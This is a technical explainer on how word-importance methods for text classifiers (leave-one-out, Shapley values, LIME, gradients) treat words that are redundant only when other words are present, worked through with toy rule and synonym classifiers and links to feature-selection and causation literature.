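# How word-importance explanations of text classifiers handle words that are redundant only when other words are present

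## Word scores, word removal and two toy classifiers

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a category or a number. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, which developers fit to many example texts instead of writing rules, so nobody can look up why a given text got a given output. Researchers have built methods to explain these outputs, and a popular kind identifies the words that mattered.

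Identifying the important words in a text is harder when one word can make another redundant. "Good" can raise the score of one review but have no effect in another because that review already contains "nice". Researchers disagree about what score "good" should get in the second review, and this disagreement also affects the tests they use to compare explanation methods.

### Scores for words

Before a neural network can process a text, another program cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer strings break into several pieces. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the blood-pressure reading 68/40 as an example. Delaunay audits five classifiers from the autumn of 2026, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each answers a question about a text in a single pass, with a probability for each allowed answer. Delaunay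 scores whole words first, arguing that people reason about words, and scores token pieces only as a check.

A feature attribution gives each feature of one input a score for how much it mattered to the classifier's output on that input. For text, the features are words or tokens. Other methods measure whether a word such as "good" matters to the classifier in general, across thousands of reviews.

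Different methods can give very different scores. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) give two lists of the ten top-scoring words in a Yelp restaurant review for one of their classifiers, which is built on the language model BERT. One list comes from the network's own attention weights, numbers that set how strongly it draws on each token. The other comes from LIME, a method that tests the classifier on altered copies of the text. The lists share only the word "enough". LIME's list includes "fresh" and "favorite", while the attention list includes a full stop.

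LIME is a post-hoc explainer, which means it produces scores for an already trained classifier. Such methods generally work on any model, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Attention weights are part of the network itself, so some researchers have called models that use them "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reply in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this claim needs checking like any other.

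The explanation needs to be checked for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the classifier did. An unfaithful explanation can still look plausible to a person, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose an explainer highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use this explainer will make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights steer them towards the correct outputs. Yet none of the highlights has anything to do with how the classifier reached its output. So the fact that "fresh" and "favorite" look like better reasons than a full stop is no evidence that LIME's list is the faithful one.

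Faithfulness has no settled formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found none in 2020, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still describes most treatments as informal or tied to a particular test. It proposes two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the input within some tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind included in the model's training.

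For overlapping words, the most important assumption behind word scores is what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They report that researchers rely on this assumption, but they don't endorse it themselves. It can fail, for example, when "good" and "nice" appear in the same review.

### Taking words away

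Many post-hoc explainers for text remove some words, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. A single function can describe the results of all such removals on one text. For any set *S* of words from the text, the subset value *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are kept. This is the output on the full text if *S* contains every word, and the output on an empty text if *S* is empty.

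The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where *v*(*S*) is the payoff that a group of players *S* can secure together; here, the players are words. A text with *d* words has 2^*d* subsets, which is 256 for eight words and over a million for twenty. Delaunay's audit therefore uses at most 512 subsets per text, which takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, went through the literature and found 26 methods that rest on taking features away. Three choices fix each of them:

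1. how the method takes features out;
2. which output of the model it watches;
3. how it summarises the effects.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and a designer must make all three choices to fully specify a method. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing options.

The first choice can change the answer. With text, one can delete a word and close the gap, or put a placeholder in its place. For example, if a classifier looks for the phrase "very good" and the text is "a very unexpectedly good film", deleting "unexpectedly" creates the phrase, though the reviewer never wrote it. Replacing the word with a placeholder does not. However, a network may never have been trained on the placeholder symbol, a point Delaunay makes about the models in the audit. Deletion can also leave a text unlike anything a person would write. If a network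 has not been trained on texts with words removed, its outputs on them may reveal little about how it treats whole texts. The second of the two 2026 conditions for faithfulness addresses this problem.

A third option is to fill the gap with random words that are plausible given the remaining words, and to average the outputs. Covert and colleagues argue that only this option agrees with the standard axioms of probability, but concede that it is hard to compute. It also changes what *v* means. For a review classifier, *v* of the empty set becomes the average output over all reviews, which may be far from 0, whereas deleting every word leaves no evidence and the classifier may return 0.

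The second choice is which output to measure. For a classifier that returns probabilities, this can be the probability *p* itself or its log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When the probability is close to 1, a large change in log-odds can correspond to a small change in probability. Delaunay illustrates this with a medical note containing two warning signs, either of which points to an emergency. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Other methods measure the model's error against the true label, and some consider only the final decision.

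The third choice is the summary. Nobody can take in a million values of *v*, so every method boils them down, either to one score per word or to a selected set of words. (Scores for pairs of words are a later extension.) The main families are these:

| Family | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (also "occlusion") | the change in output when one word goes and all others stay |
| Shapley values (SHAP is the best-known version) | a word's added value, averaged over all orders in which the words could come in |
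| Local surrogates (LIME) | the weights of a simple additive formula, fitted to the outputs on many thinned-out copies of the text |
| Sufficient subsets | a small set of words that alone preserves the prediction |
| Removal sets | a small set of words whose joint removal changes the decision |
| Interaction indices | for two words, whether they are worth more or less together than the sum of their separate effects |

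The table leaves out some well-known methods because they use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the network's numerical input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare gradient methods with removal methods and conclude that all of these methods make assumptions about what an absent feature is or what to compare the input with. For methods based on Shapley values, they often regard the definition of *v* as the most consequential choice.

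### The rule classifier

With a real network, one can always blame a strange explanation on strange behaviour by the network, since nobody knows what the network does. A toy classifier with published rules removes that excuse. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, devised one for film reviews. It goes through its rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

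- if the text contains "very good", return 0.9;
- otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7;
- otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6;
- otherwise, return 0.

The output measures sentiment from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), with 0 as neutral. Camburu and colleagues treat scores at least 0.1 apart as significantly different sentiments, so a change from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as significant.

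The first example is the sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice." Each word counts as one token, so the sentence has eight tokens and 256 subsets. The rules ignore six of the words, which leaves four cases to consider.

| Words kept | *v*(*S*) | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | none |
| good | 0.6 | "good" |
| nice | 0.7 | "nice" |
| good, nice | 0.7 | "nice" |

The second example is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Three of its ten words can make a difference, which gives eight cases.

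| Words kept | *v*(*S*) | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 | none |
| very | 0 | none |
| good | 0.6 | "good" |
| nice | 0.7 | "nice" |
| nice, very | 0.7 | "nice" |
| nice, good | 0.7 | "nice" |
| very, good | 0.9 | "very good" |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 | "very good" |

Deleting words and replacing them with a neutral placeholder give the same two tables, because "very" and "good" are already adjacent in the second sentence. The choice of output matters more. If the output is only whether the score exceeds 0.5, the first sentence passes with "good" alone, "nice" alone or both, so the output no longer shows the difference between "good" and "nice".

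In the second table, unlike the first, a word that is redundant next to some words can matter once another word is added. When "nice" is present, adding "good" leaves the output at 0.7. When "very" is present too, adding "good" changes the output, because it completes the phrase that yields 0.9.

### The synonym classifier

The rule classifier mixes several effects, since its words differ in strength and two of them form a phrase. The synonym classifier is a made-up case that leaves only one kind of overlap. It has a list of *k* synonyms, say "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" for *k* = 3, and one separate word *c*, say "funny". It returns 0.6 if at least one of the synonyms occurs, however many there are, and adds 0.25 if *c* occurs. In symbols, for a text that contains all *k* synonyms and *c*:

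*v*(*S*) = 0.6 · [*S* contains at least one synonym] + 0.25 · [*S* contains *c*]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

| Synonyms kept | *c* kept? | *v*(*S*) | Number of such subsets | For *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| none | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| one or more | no | 0.6 | 2^*k* − 1 | 7 |
| one or more | yes | 0.85 | 2^*k* − 1 | 7 |

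The synonyms are interchangeable. The first one added contributes the full 0.6 and the rest add nothing, while *c* adds 0.25 regardless of which other words are present. The synonyms as a group are therefore worth more than twice as much as *c*, however many there are. Any method that gives each word its own score needs a rule for how the 0.6 counts toward the synonyms' scores.

Toy classifiers like these don't directly prove anything about large networks. Camburu and colleagues argue that an explainer's behaviour on simple rules is likely to persist on complex models, because researchers have found that neural networks sometimes rely on simple combinations of words. Their argument rests on plausibility, but at least one example is consistent with it. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural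 network for film reviews handled the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". By their measure, "worst" and "awful" each cancelled the other's influence, much as two synonyms do in the toy classifier.

The toy classifiers have no hidden parts, so readers can check every table entry against the rules. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7 with or without "good", as long as "nice" stays. Without "nice", the output is 0.6 with "good" and 0 without it. No further experiment on this classifier could add anything to those four rows, but they leave open how much "good" mattered to the 0.7.

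## What it means for a word to be redundant given others

In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", "good" is redundant only because "nice" is there too. A definition of redundancy therefore has to specify which other words are present.

The definitions rest on the added value of a word *i* to a set *S* of other words:

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* ∪ {*i*} is the set *S* with *i* put in. In this eight-word sentence each word has 128 added values, one for each subset of the other seven.

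### Definitions

- A word is irrelevant to an input if its added value is zero for every subset of the other words.
- A word is redundant given a set *C* of other words if its added value is zero for every subset that contains all of *C*, but not for every subset that lacks some of *C*. It is conditionally redundant if at least one such *C* exists.
- Redundancy between two words is directional if *i* is redundant given *j* but *j* is not redundant given *i*. It is mutual if each is redundant given the other.
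- A set of words is a redundant group if each of them is redundant given any one of the others.

The "but not" clause excludes words like "movie", which add nothing with or without "nice". *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) uses the term differently, calling a feature redundant if changing it never changes the model's output on any input. This condition is even stronger than irrelevance to one text, and "good" doesn't meet it.

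Because the definition covers "every subset", "good" is not redundant given "nice" in the rule classifier's second sentence, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". It still adds something when "very" is also present.

| Text | Word | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | good | redundant given "nice" |
| | nice | never redundant; adds 0.1 to "good" |
| | other six | irrelevant |
| Second sentence | nice | redundant given "very" and "good" together |
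| | good | never redundant; adds 0.2 to "nice, very" |
| | very | never redundant; adds 0.2 to "nice, good" |
| | other seven | irrelevant |
| Synonym classifier | each synonym | redundant given any one other synonym |
| | *c* | never redundant; always adds 0.25 |

The redundancy in the first sentence is directional, and the synonyms form a redundant group. In the second sentence, "nice" is redundant only when both "good" and "very" are present. It still adds 0.1 when only "good" is present and 0.7 when only "very" is, so checking only pairs of words misses the redundancy.

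Mutually redundant words are interchangeable. If *i* and *j* are mutually redundant, then for any *S* that contains neither of them,

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*})

so swapping one for the other never changes the output. Redundancy also passes along chains. Suppose "fine" is redundant given "good", and "good" is redundant given "great". Take any set of words that contains "great" and add "fine". The output is the same as if one had added both "fine" and "good", because "good" adds nothing next to "great". That in turn is the same as adding only "good", because "fine" adds nothing next to "good". And adding only "good" changes nothing. Hence "fine" is redundant given "great".

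Even if each of several words is redundant given the others, one cannot necessarily delete them all. With three synonyms, one can delete any two, but the third is then no longer redundant, because the words that made it redundant are gone.

Real networks can also show directional redundancy. In the film review from Masoomi and colleagues, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the presence of "worst" removes the influence of "surprisingly", but not vice versa. Their definition is looser than the one above. It takes a weighted sum of a word's added values over the subsets that contain the other word (a measure they call bivariate Shapley) and counts the word as redundant if the sum is zero. Positive and negative added values can therefore cancel, and an irrelevant word always counts as redundant. Because of the possible cancellation, their proof that redundancy is transitive assumes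 that adding a word never lowers *v*, which the word-by-word definition doesn't need to assume.

### A word that switches others off

The words so far were redundant because other words supplied the same kind of evidence. A word can also be redundant because another word makes the classifier ignore it. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice", and subtracts 0.5 for "dull", but if the text contains "overall", it counts only the words after it. In the text "Good cast, nice music, overall dull", the classifier ignores "good" and "nice" and counts only "dull".

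| Kept from "good" and "nice" | Nothing else | "dull" | "overall" | "overall" and "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| good | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| nice | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| both | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Without "overall", "good" adds 0.3 and "nice" adds 0.4 whether or not the other is present, so neither makes the other redundant. With "overall", both add nothing, so each is redundant given "overall", even though that word expresses no sentiment and has a value of 0 by itself. Someone testing "good" and "nice" will think them irrelevant if "overall" is always present, and fully independent if it is always absent.

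"Redundant" is a slightly odd word when "overall" causes the redundancy, since "overall" doesn't repeat the praise. The definition covers both situations, but we can tell them apart by removing the word that causes the redundancy. Removing "nice" from the rule classifier's first sentence lowers the output only from 0.7 to 0.6, because "good" nearly makes up for it. Removing "overall" raises the output from −0.5 to 0.2, because the praise counts again.

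### Joint need, cancellation and repetition

Several other patterns are easy to confuse with redundancy. The simplest versions need only two words, *a* and *b*.

| Pattern | Neither | *a* | *b* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual redundancy | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Joint need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Independent evidence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

In joint need, each word adds nothing alone and 0.6 when the other is present, which is the reverse of mutual redundancy. An explanation that shows only that both words mattered fits either pattern, as Camburu and colleagues point out. In the rule classifier, the dependence in "very good" is one-sided, because "very" adds something only when "good" is present, while "good" adds 0.6 without "very".

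When two synonyms are redundant, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. Cancellation is the opposite, since removing either word alone changes the output but removing both doesn't.

Camburu and colleagues give the example of a beer review: "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." Their classifier adds 1 for the appearance and 0.6 for the smell, subtracts 0.6 for the taste, and caps the output at 1. The full review scores 1. Deleting "good" lowers the output to 0.4, and deleting both "good" and "bad" brings it back to 1. Deleting only "bad" gives a sum of 1.6, which the cap reduces to 1. The output doesn't change, so "bad" is conditionally redundant by the definition above. Without the cap, deleting "bad" would have raised the output by 0.6.

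Whether a repeated word is redundant depends on the classifier. If the classifier only checks whether "superb" occurs, each of two occurrences is redundant given the other. If it adds a fixed amount to its score for each occurrence, neither is redundant.

Redundancy can be one-way even between identical words, depending on their positions. Another of Camburu and colleagues' classifiers scores only the taste of a beer and attaches each sentiment word to the nearest word for an aspect such as taste or smell. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the first "amazing" attaches to the taste and the second to the smell. The first makes the second redundant, but not the reverse, because the second contributes nothing to the taste score as long as "smell" is present. Removing both "smell" and the first "amazing" attaches the second to "Tastes" and restores the full score. Camburu and colleagues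 consider this an artefact of removal. It makes the second "amazing" look like a backup for the first, although the second plays no part in how the classifier scores the original sentence.

Under the same set of rules, redundancy arises from taking a maximum. When several sentiment words of the same sign attach to one aspect, the strongest sets the score. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "good" and "refreshing" are both worth 0.6, so each is redundant given the other. If one were stronger, only the weaker one would be redundant.

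### Evidence that saturates

Words can look redundant even when a classifier adds up the evidence from each one in full. Suppose the log-odds *L* of a favourable review start at −2 and rise by 4 for each positive word. The probability of a favourable review is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)).

| Positive words | Log-odds | Probability | Probability added by the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | |
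| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.002 |

The second word raises the probability by less than a sixth as much as the first, so it looks nearly redundant. In log-odds, it adds 4, exactly as much as the first. The probability rises less the second time because it is already close to 1, even though the words don't overlap at all inside the model.

The effect becomes exact if the output is only the final decision. Bassan and colleagues study additive models of this type, in which a step function assigns class 1 if the sum is at least zero and class 0 otherwise. With the numbers above, one positive word is enough for class 1, so two positive words are each redundant for the decision given the other, even though they remain fully independent in the sum.

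Near-redundancy in probability can disappear in log-odds, as the table shows, but exact redundancy doesn't depend on the scale. If adding a word leaves the probability exactly the same, it leaves the log-odds the same too. For example, if the synonym classifier's 0.6 were a probability, the second synonym would still add nothing after conversion to log-odds. So one way to separate overlap from saturation is to compute the added values on both scales.

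The added values of a neural network are seldom exactly zero, so in practice one has to choose a tolerance and treat smaller values as zero. With Camburu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 for a significant difference, applied here to probabilities, the second positive word's added value would still count, but the third's would be treated as zero. Masoomi and colleagues use a far stricter threshold of 0.00001 in their experiments, though they apply it to their weighted sums. A tolerance also weakens the three-step chain argument, because if each step can be off by up to 0.01, the conclusion can be off by up to 0.03. In a long chain of near-synonyms, the first and last words may not be redundant given each other.

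### Redundancy in the text

A word can also be redundant in the sense that a reader could guess it from the rest of the text, as "Angeles" can often be guessed from "Los". This predictability is a property of English, and a classifier may or may not use it. "Superb" and "excellent" may seldom occur in the same review, so neither helps predict the other, but the synonym classifier still treats them as mutually redundant.

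Whether an explanation method confuses irrelevant words with conditionally redundant ones depends on how it removes words. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if the text contains "Angeles" and 0 otherwise. If the method deletes words, "Los" is irrelevant because adding it to any subset leaves the output unchanged. Suppose instead that the method replaces removed words with plausible ones, and that it fills the gap after "Los" with "Angeles" nine times out of ten but never inserts "Angeles" when "Los" is missing. Then *v*, the classifier's average output, is 0 when no words are kept, 0.9 when only "Los" is kept, and 1 whenever "Angeles" is kept. "Los" is then conditionally redundant because it raises the output only when "Angeles" is not kept, even though the classifier never uses it.

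For their film review, Masoomi and colleagues define *v* in this second way, as the expected output given the words kept. Under that definition, some of the redundancy between "worst" and "awful" could come from reviewers' tendency to use both words, rather than from the network.

Researchers on feature selection, the task of choosing which features to train a classifier on, dealt with redundancy long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tested four definitions of relevance on an example with five yes-or-no features. The label is 1 if exactly one of *X*₁ and *X*₂ is 1. *X*₄ is always the opposite of *X*₂, and *X*₅ is always the opposite of *X*₃.

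Predicting the label requires *X*₁ and either *X*₂ or *X*₄, while *X*₃ and *X*₅ are useless. None of the four definitions matches this. Under two of them, only *X*₁ is relevant, because *X*₂ and *X*₄ can each replace the other. Under another, all five features are relevant. Under the remaining one, none is, because no single feature provides any information about the label by itself. John and colleagues concluded that relevance needs two degrees.

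Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, state them in terms of the best possible classifier for the data, one that knows all the true probabilities:

- a feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier worse;
- it is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but adding it to some subset of the other features makes the classifier better;
- otherwise it is irrelevant.

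So *X*₁ is strongly relevant, *X*₂ and *X*₄ are weakly relevant, and the other two are irrelevant.

The words of a single text divide in the same way. If a relevant word adds something to the set of all the other words, it can't be redundant given any *C*, because that set contains every possible *C*. If it adds nothing to that set, it is redundant given all the other words, and perhaps given far fewer. Conditionally redundant words therefore correspond to weakly relevant features, and words that are never redundant to strongly relevant ones.

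The correspondence is only formal, because Kohavi and John's definitions describe the data, and a trained classifier may use the data badly. In one of their examples, three independent features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if *X*₃ is 1 or if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both 1. All three features are strongly relevant, but a classifier that can only check whether every feature on some list has a required value does best by checking *X*₃ alone, which gives the right label 87.5% of the time. An explanation of that classifier should give *X*₁ and *X*₂ no importance.

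Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argue that finding the relevant features is not enough when there are very many features, and propose analyzing redundancy separately. In their definition, a weakly relevant feature is redundant, and so can be dropped, if some set of other features carries all its information about both the label and the remaining features. The condition about the remaining features prevents dropping a feature that looks useless now but becomes useful in combination with another, as when "good" adds nothing to "nice" unless "very" is also present.

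In feature selection, either of two identical features can be dropped, because a classifier trained on the other will do equally well. But an explanation concerns an existing classifier and a text that contains both words, so choosing one of them at random could suggest that the other had no effect.

### Both would do, or one acted first

Philosophers of causation have a similar problem. In a case of overdetermination, two bricks hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Both bricks seem to be causes equally. In a case of pre-emption, the first brick breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame. The second brick would have broken the window if the first had missed.

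The simplest counterfactual test, whether the window would have stayed whole without a given brick, identifies no brick as a cause in either case. David Lewis proposed the best-known counterfactual theory, which is more elaborate, in 1973 and later revised it heavily because of doubts about pre-emption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose testing whether the effect follows from the cause once information about whether the effect occurred is set aside. They claim that this test handles both overdetermination and pre-emption, and that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail on some cases.

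Two text classifiers can work differently and still make the same words redundant. One program might check for "superb", return 0.6 if it finds it, and check for "excellent" only if it doesn't. Another might check for both words and return 0.6 if it finds at least one. In a text with both words, the first program never checks for "excellent", while the second finds both. The programs still return the same output for every subset of the words, so the words are mutually redundant in both.

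The rule classifier raises the same difficulty. It checks for "nice" before "good", so in the first sentence it stops before reaching "good". A program that looked up all three scores and returned the highest would produce the same two tables of *v*. Directional redundancy is therefore no evidence that one word acted first. Here it reflects only that 0.7 is more than 0.6. Any explanation method that relies only on *v* must give both programs the same explanation. Finding out whether "good" played any part in the 0.7 would require looking at the steps inside the program.

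## Why removing one word at a time misleads

The simplest way to find out whether "good" mattered is to delete it and run the classifier again. The drop in output is the word's leave-one-out score. If *N* is the set of all words in a text, the score of word *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ {*i*})

where *N* ∖ {*i*} is the text without *i*. Scoring all eight words of "The movie was good, it was actually nice" takes nine runs of the classifier, compared with 256 for every subset.

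Removing "nice" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.6, so "nice" scores 0.1. Removing "good" leaves the output at 0.7, so "good" scores 0. The same subtraction for the other toy texts gives the following scores. Words not listed score 0.

| Text | Output | Leave-one-out scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.7 | nice 0.1, good 0 | 0.1 |
| Second sentence | 0.9 | very 0.2, good 0.2, nice 0 | 0.4 |
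| Synonym classifier, two or more synonyms | 0.85 | *c* 0.25, each synonym 0 | 0.25 |

The output on an empty text is 0 in all three cases, so the scores leave most of the output unexplained. In the last row, "funny" has the highest score and "superb" scores the same as words like "the", even though the synonyms together contribute 0.6 of the 0.85.

### From "no change" to "unimportant"

People who read a score of 0 as a sign that the word is unimportant are relying on three premises:

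1. Removing the word from the full text leaves the output unchanged.
2. If a word adds nothing to the rest of the full text, it adds nothing to any smaller set of words either.
3. A word that adds nothing to any set of words is unimportant.

The first is a measurement, and the third is close to the definition of an irrelevant word. The second is false for "good", which adds nothing when the other seven words are present but adds 0.6 when "nice" is removed.

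The leave-one-out score for "good" uses only one of the word's 128 added values, the one for the largest set. That set contains every word that could make "good" redundant. By the definitions above, a score of 0 means that a word is either irrelevant or conditionally redundant. A score other than 0 proves that the word is relevant, so Camburu and colleagues could use single removals in a 2019 test to identify words that were certainly relevant.

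The score is still accurate and sufficient for someone who only wants to know the effect of a single edit. If the reviewer had left out "good" and written everything else, the output would have been the same.

The score misleads when people use it to measure a word's contribution. For example, "superb" might score 0.6 in a review that contains no synonym for it. If the reviewer adds "excellent", both words score 0.

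Deleting all the words that score 0 is also unsafe. In the earlier example with three synonyms, it would lower the output from 0.85 to 0.25. It happens to leave the output unchanged in the rule classifier's two sentences, where "nice" alone still gives 0.7 and "very good" alone still gives 0.9.

### Removing more words at once

Removing pairs of words as well solves the problem for two synonyms, but not for larger groups. Removing both synonyms lowers the output by 0.6, but if there are three, removing any two leaves one behind and the output doesn't change. In general, a test that removes up to *m* words at a time misses a group of *m* + 1 synonyms, because at least one of them always remains.

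Nobody knows beforehand how many words, *m*, have to be removed together, and the number of combinations to test rises quickly with *m*. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four.

Removing pairs also shows that single scores can err in both directions within one text. In "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the drops are:

| Words removed | Output left | Drop | Sum of their single scores |
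|---|---|---|---|
| very, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| nice, very | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| nice, good | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Removing "nice" and "good" together reduces the score to zero, but their single scores add up to only 0.2. The single scores for "very" and "good" add up to too much, because removing either word breaks the phrase, so each word is credited with the phrase's full 0.2.

The overcount grows with the number of words that depend on each other. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a function that multiplies three inputs. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero, so each input scores 24 and the scores sum to 72.

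Overcounting and undercounting can also cancel out. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 if a text contains "superb" or "excellent", and another 0.4 if it contains both "laughed" and "cried". For a text with all four words, the output is 0.8. "Laughed" and "cried" score 0.4 each, and the other two score 0. The scores add up to the output even though "superb" and "excellent", which score 0, account for half of it.

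### Where the method is exact

Single removal gives the full picture if the classifier simply adds up its evidence:

*v*(*S*) = *b* + the sum of *w*ⱼ over all words *j* in *S*

Here *b* is the output on an empty text and *w*ⱼ is a fixed weight for word *j*. Removing word *i* lowers the output by *w*ᵢ, whichever other words are present, so measuring one of a word's added values gives all of them. The scores sum to *v*(*N*) − *b*. The word *c* in the synonym classifier behaves this way.

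Whether a classifier is additive can depend on the output scale. The saturating classifier from the previous section adds up log-odds, so it is additive in log-odds but not in probability. In a review with two positive words, each word has a leave-one-out score of 0.117 in probability, but together they raise the probability by 0.878. In log-odds, each word scores 4, and the sum of 8 exactly matches their combined effect.

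Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, consider it an advantage that the scores don't sum to the output when features interact, because there is then no reason to force the whole output into scores for single features. They still remove one feature at a time, with each removal giving one term of a Shapley value, but they report the joint effect of two features as a separate number. If we apply their formula to a text with two synonyms, using deletion, the single effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 0.6. The joint effect reveals the redundancy, but only if someone examines that pair.

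### The gradient as a very small removal

Gradient methods make a similar check with a much smaller change to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products for each word. This approximates every word's leave-one-out score with one forward and one backward pass through the network, instead of a separate run for each word.

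The gradient approximation assumes that the output would keep changing at the same rate until the word was gone. But the rate can be zero when many words already support the same output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Lowering one slightly also changes nothing, because the sum stays above the cap. Leave-one-out and the gradient therefore both give each input a score of 0, although removing both inputs would lower the output to 0.

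The gradient also fails in some cases where removal works. If the first input is 2 and the second is 0, removing the first lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient for the first input is zero because the inputs add up to more than the cap of 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input chosen by the user, and requires the contributions to sum to the difference in output. With a reference of 0 for both inputs, each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Along the straight path here, the gradient of each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each again gets 0.5. Both methods succeed because they take account of input values below the cap, where neither input makes the other redundant.

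### An old objection

Researchers pointed out the problem before neural networks dominated text classification. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining a prediction by hiding one feature at a time. Their method averages the model's predictions over the hidden feature's possible values and subtracts that average from the original prediction. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this approach "myopic" and warn that it can go badly wrong with any form of redundancy.

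An example is the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. If either value is hidden, the other is enough to show that the result is 1. Hiding one value at a time would therefore lead us to conclude that neither value affects the result.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's correction to removing one feature at a time uses every subset of the features. In a classifier that returns 1 if either of two features is 1, both features may be 1. If both values are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the result is 1 is 3/4. Knowing either value raises it to 1, and knowing both doesn't raise it further. Either value alone therefore adds 1/4, and so does the pair. The method splits the pair's 1/4 equally, so each feature gets a score of 1/8, called its Shapley value. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so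 Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the scores from random samples.

Single removal nevertheless became a common method for text. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They did this for three kinds of neural network and averaged each word's scores over all the test sentences that contained it. For the most accurate network, the top three words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Even a sensible-looking list like this can hide redundancy. If a word of praise often appears next to another, its average will be low even if the network responds strongly to it when it appears alone.

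Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose joint removal changes the classifier's decision. Such a set can reveal synonyms that single removals miss. They introduced this method to study phrases and longer passages. Finding the smallest set requires trying every combination of words, so they trained a second model to approximate it. They tested the approach on hotel reviews averaging 120 words.

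Another of their experiments did find redundancy, though in word embeddings. They trained networks on tasks such as identifying parts of speech, using embeddings of 50 numbers per word. For one type of embedding, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th dominated instead. Performance didn't fall even when they removed both and retrained again. The embeddings therefore contain the same useful information more than once. But because retraining produced new networks, the experiment doesn't show that the original ones would have relied on the 26th number if the 31st had been removed.

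### Removing the least important word again and again

If low-scoring words were unimportant, deleting them one after another would leave the important ones. Feng and colleagues tried this with a procedure called input reduction, which removes the lowest-scoring word, recomputes the scores for the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They also used a search that considered up to five low-scoring words at each step, to find the shortest possible result.

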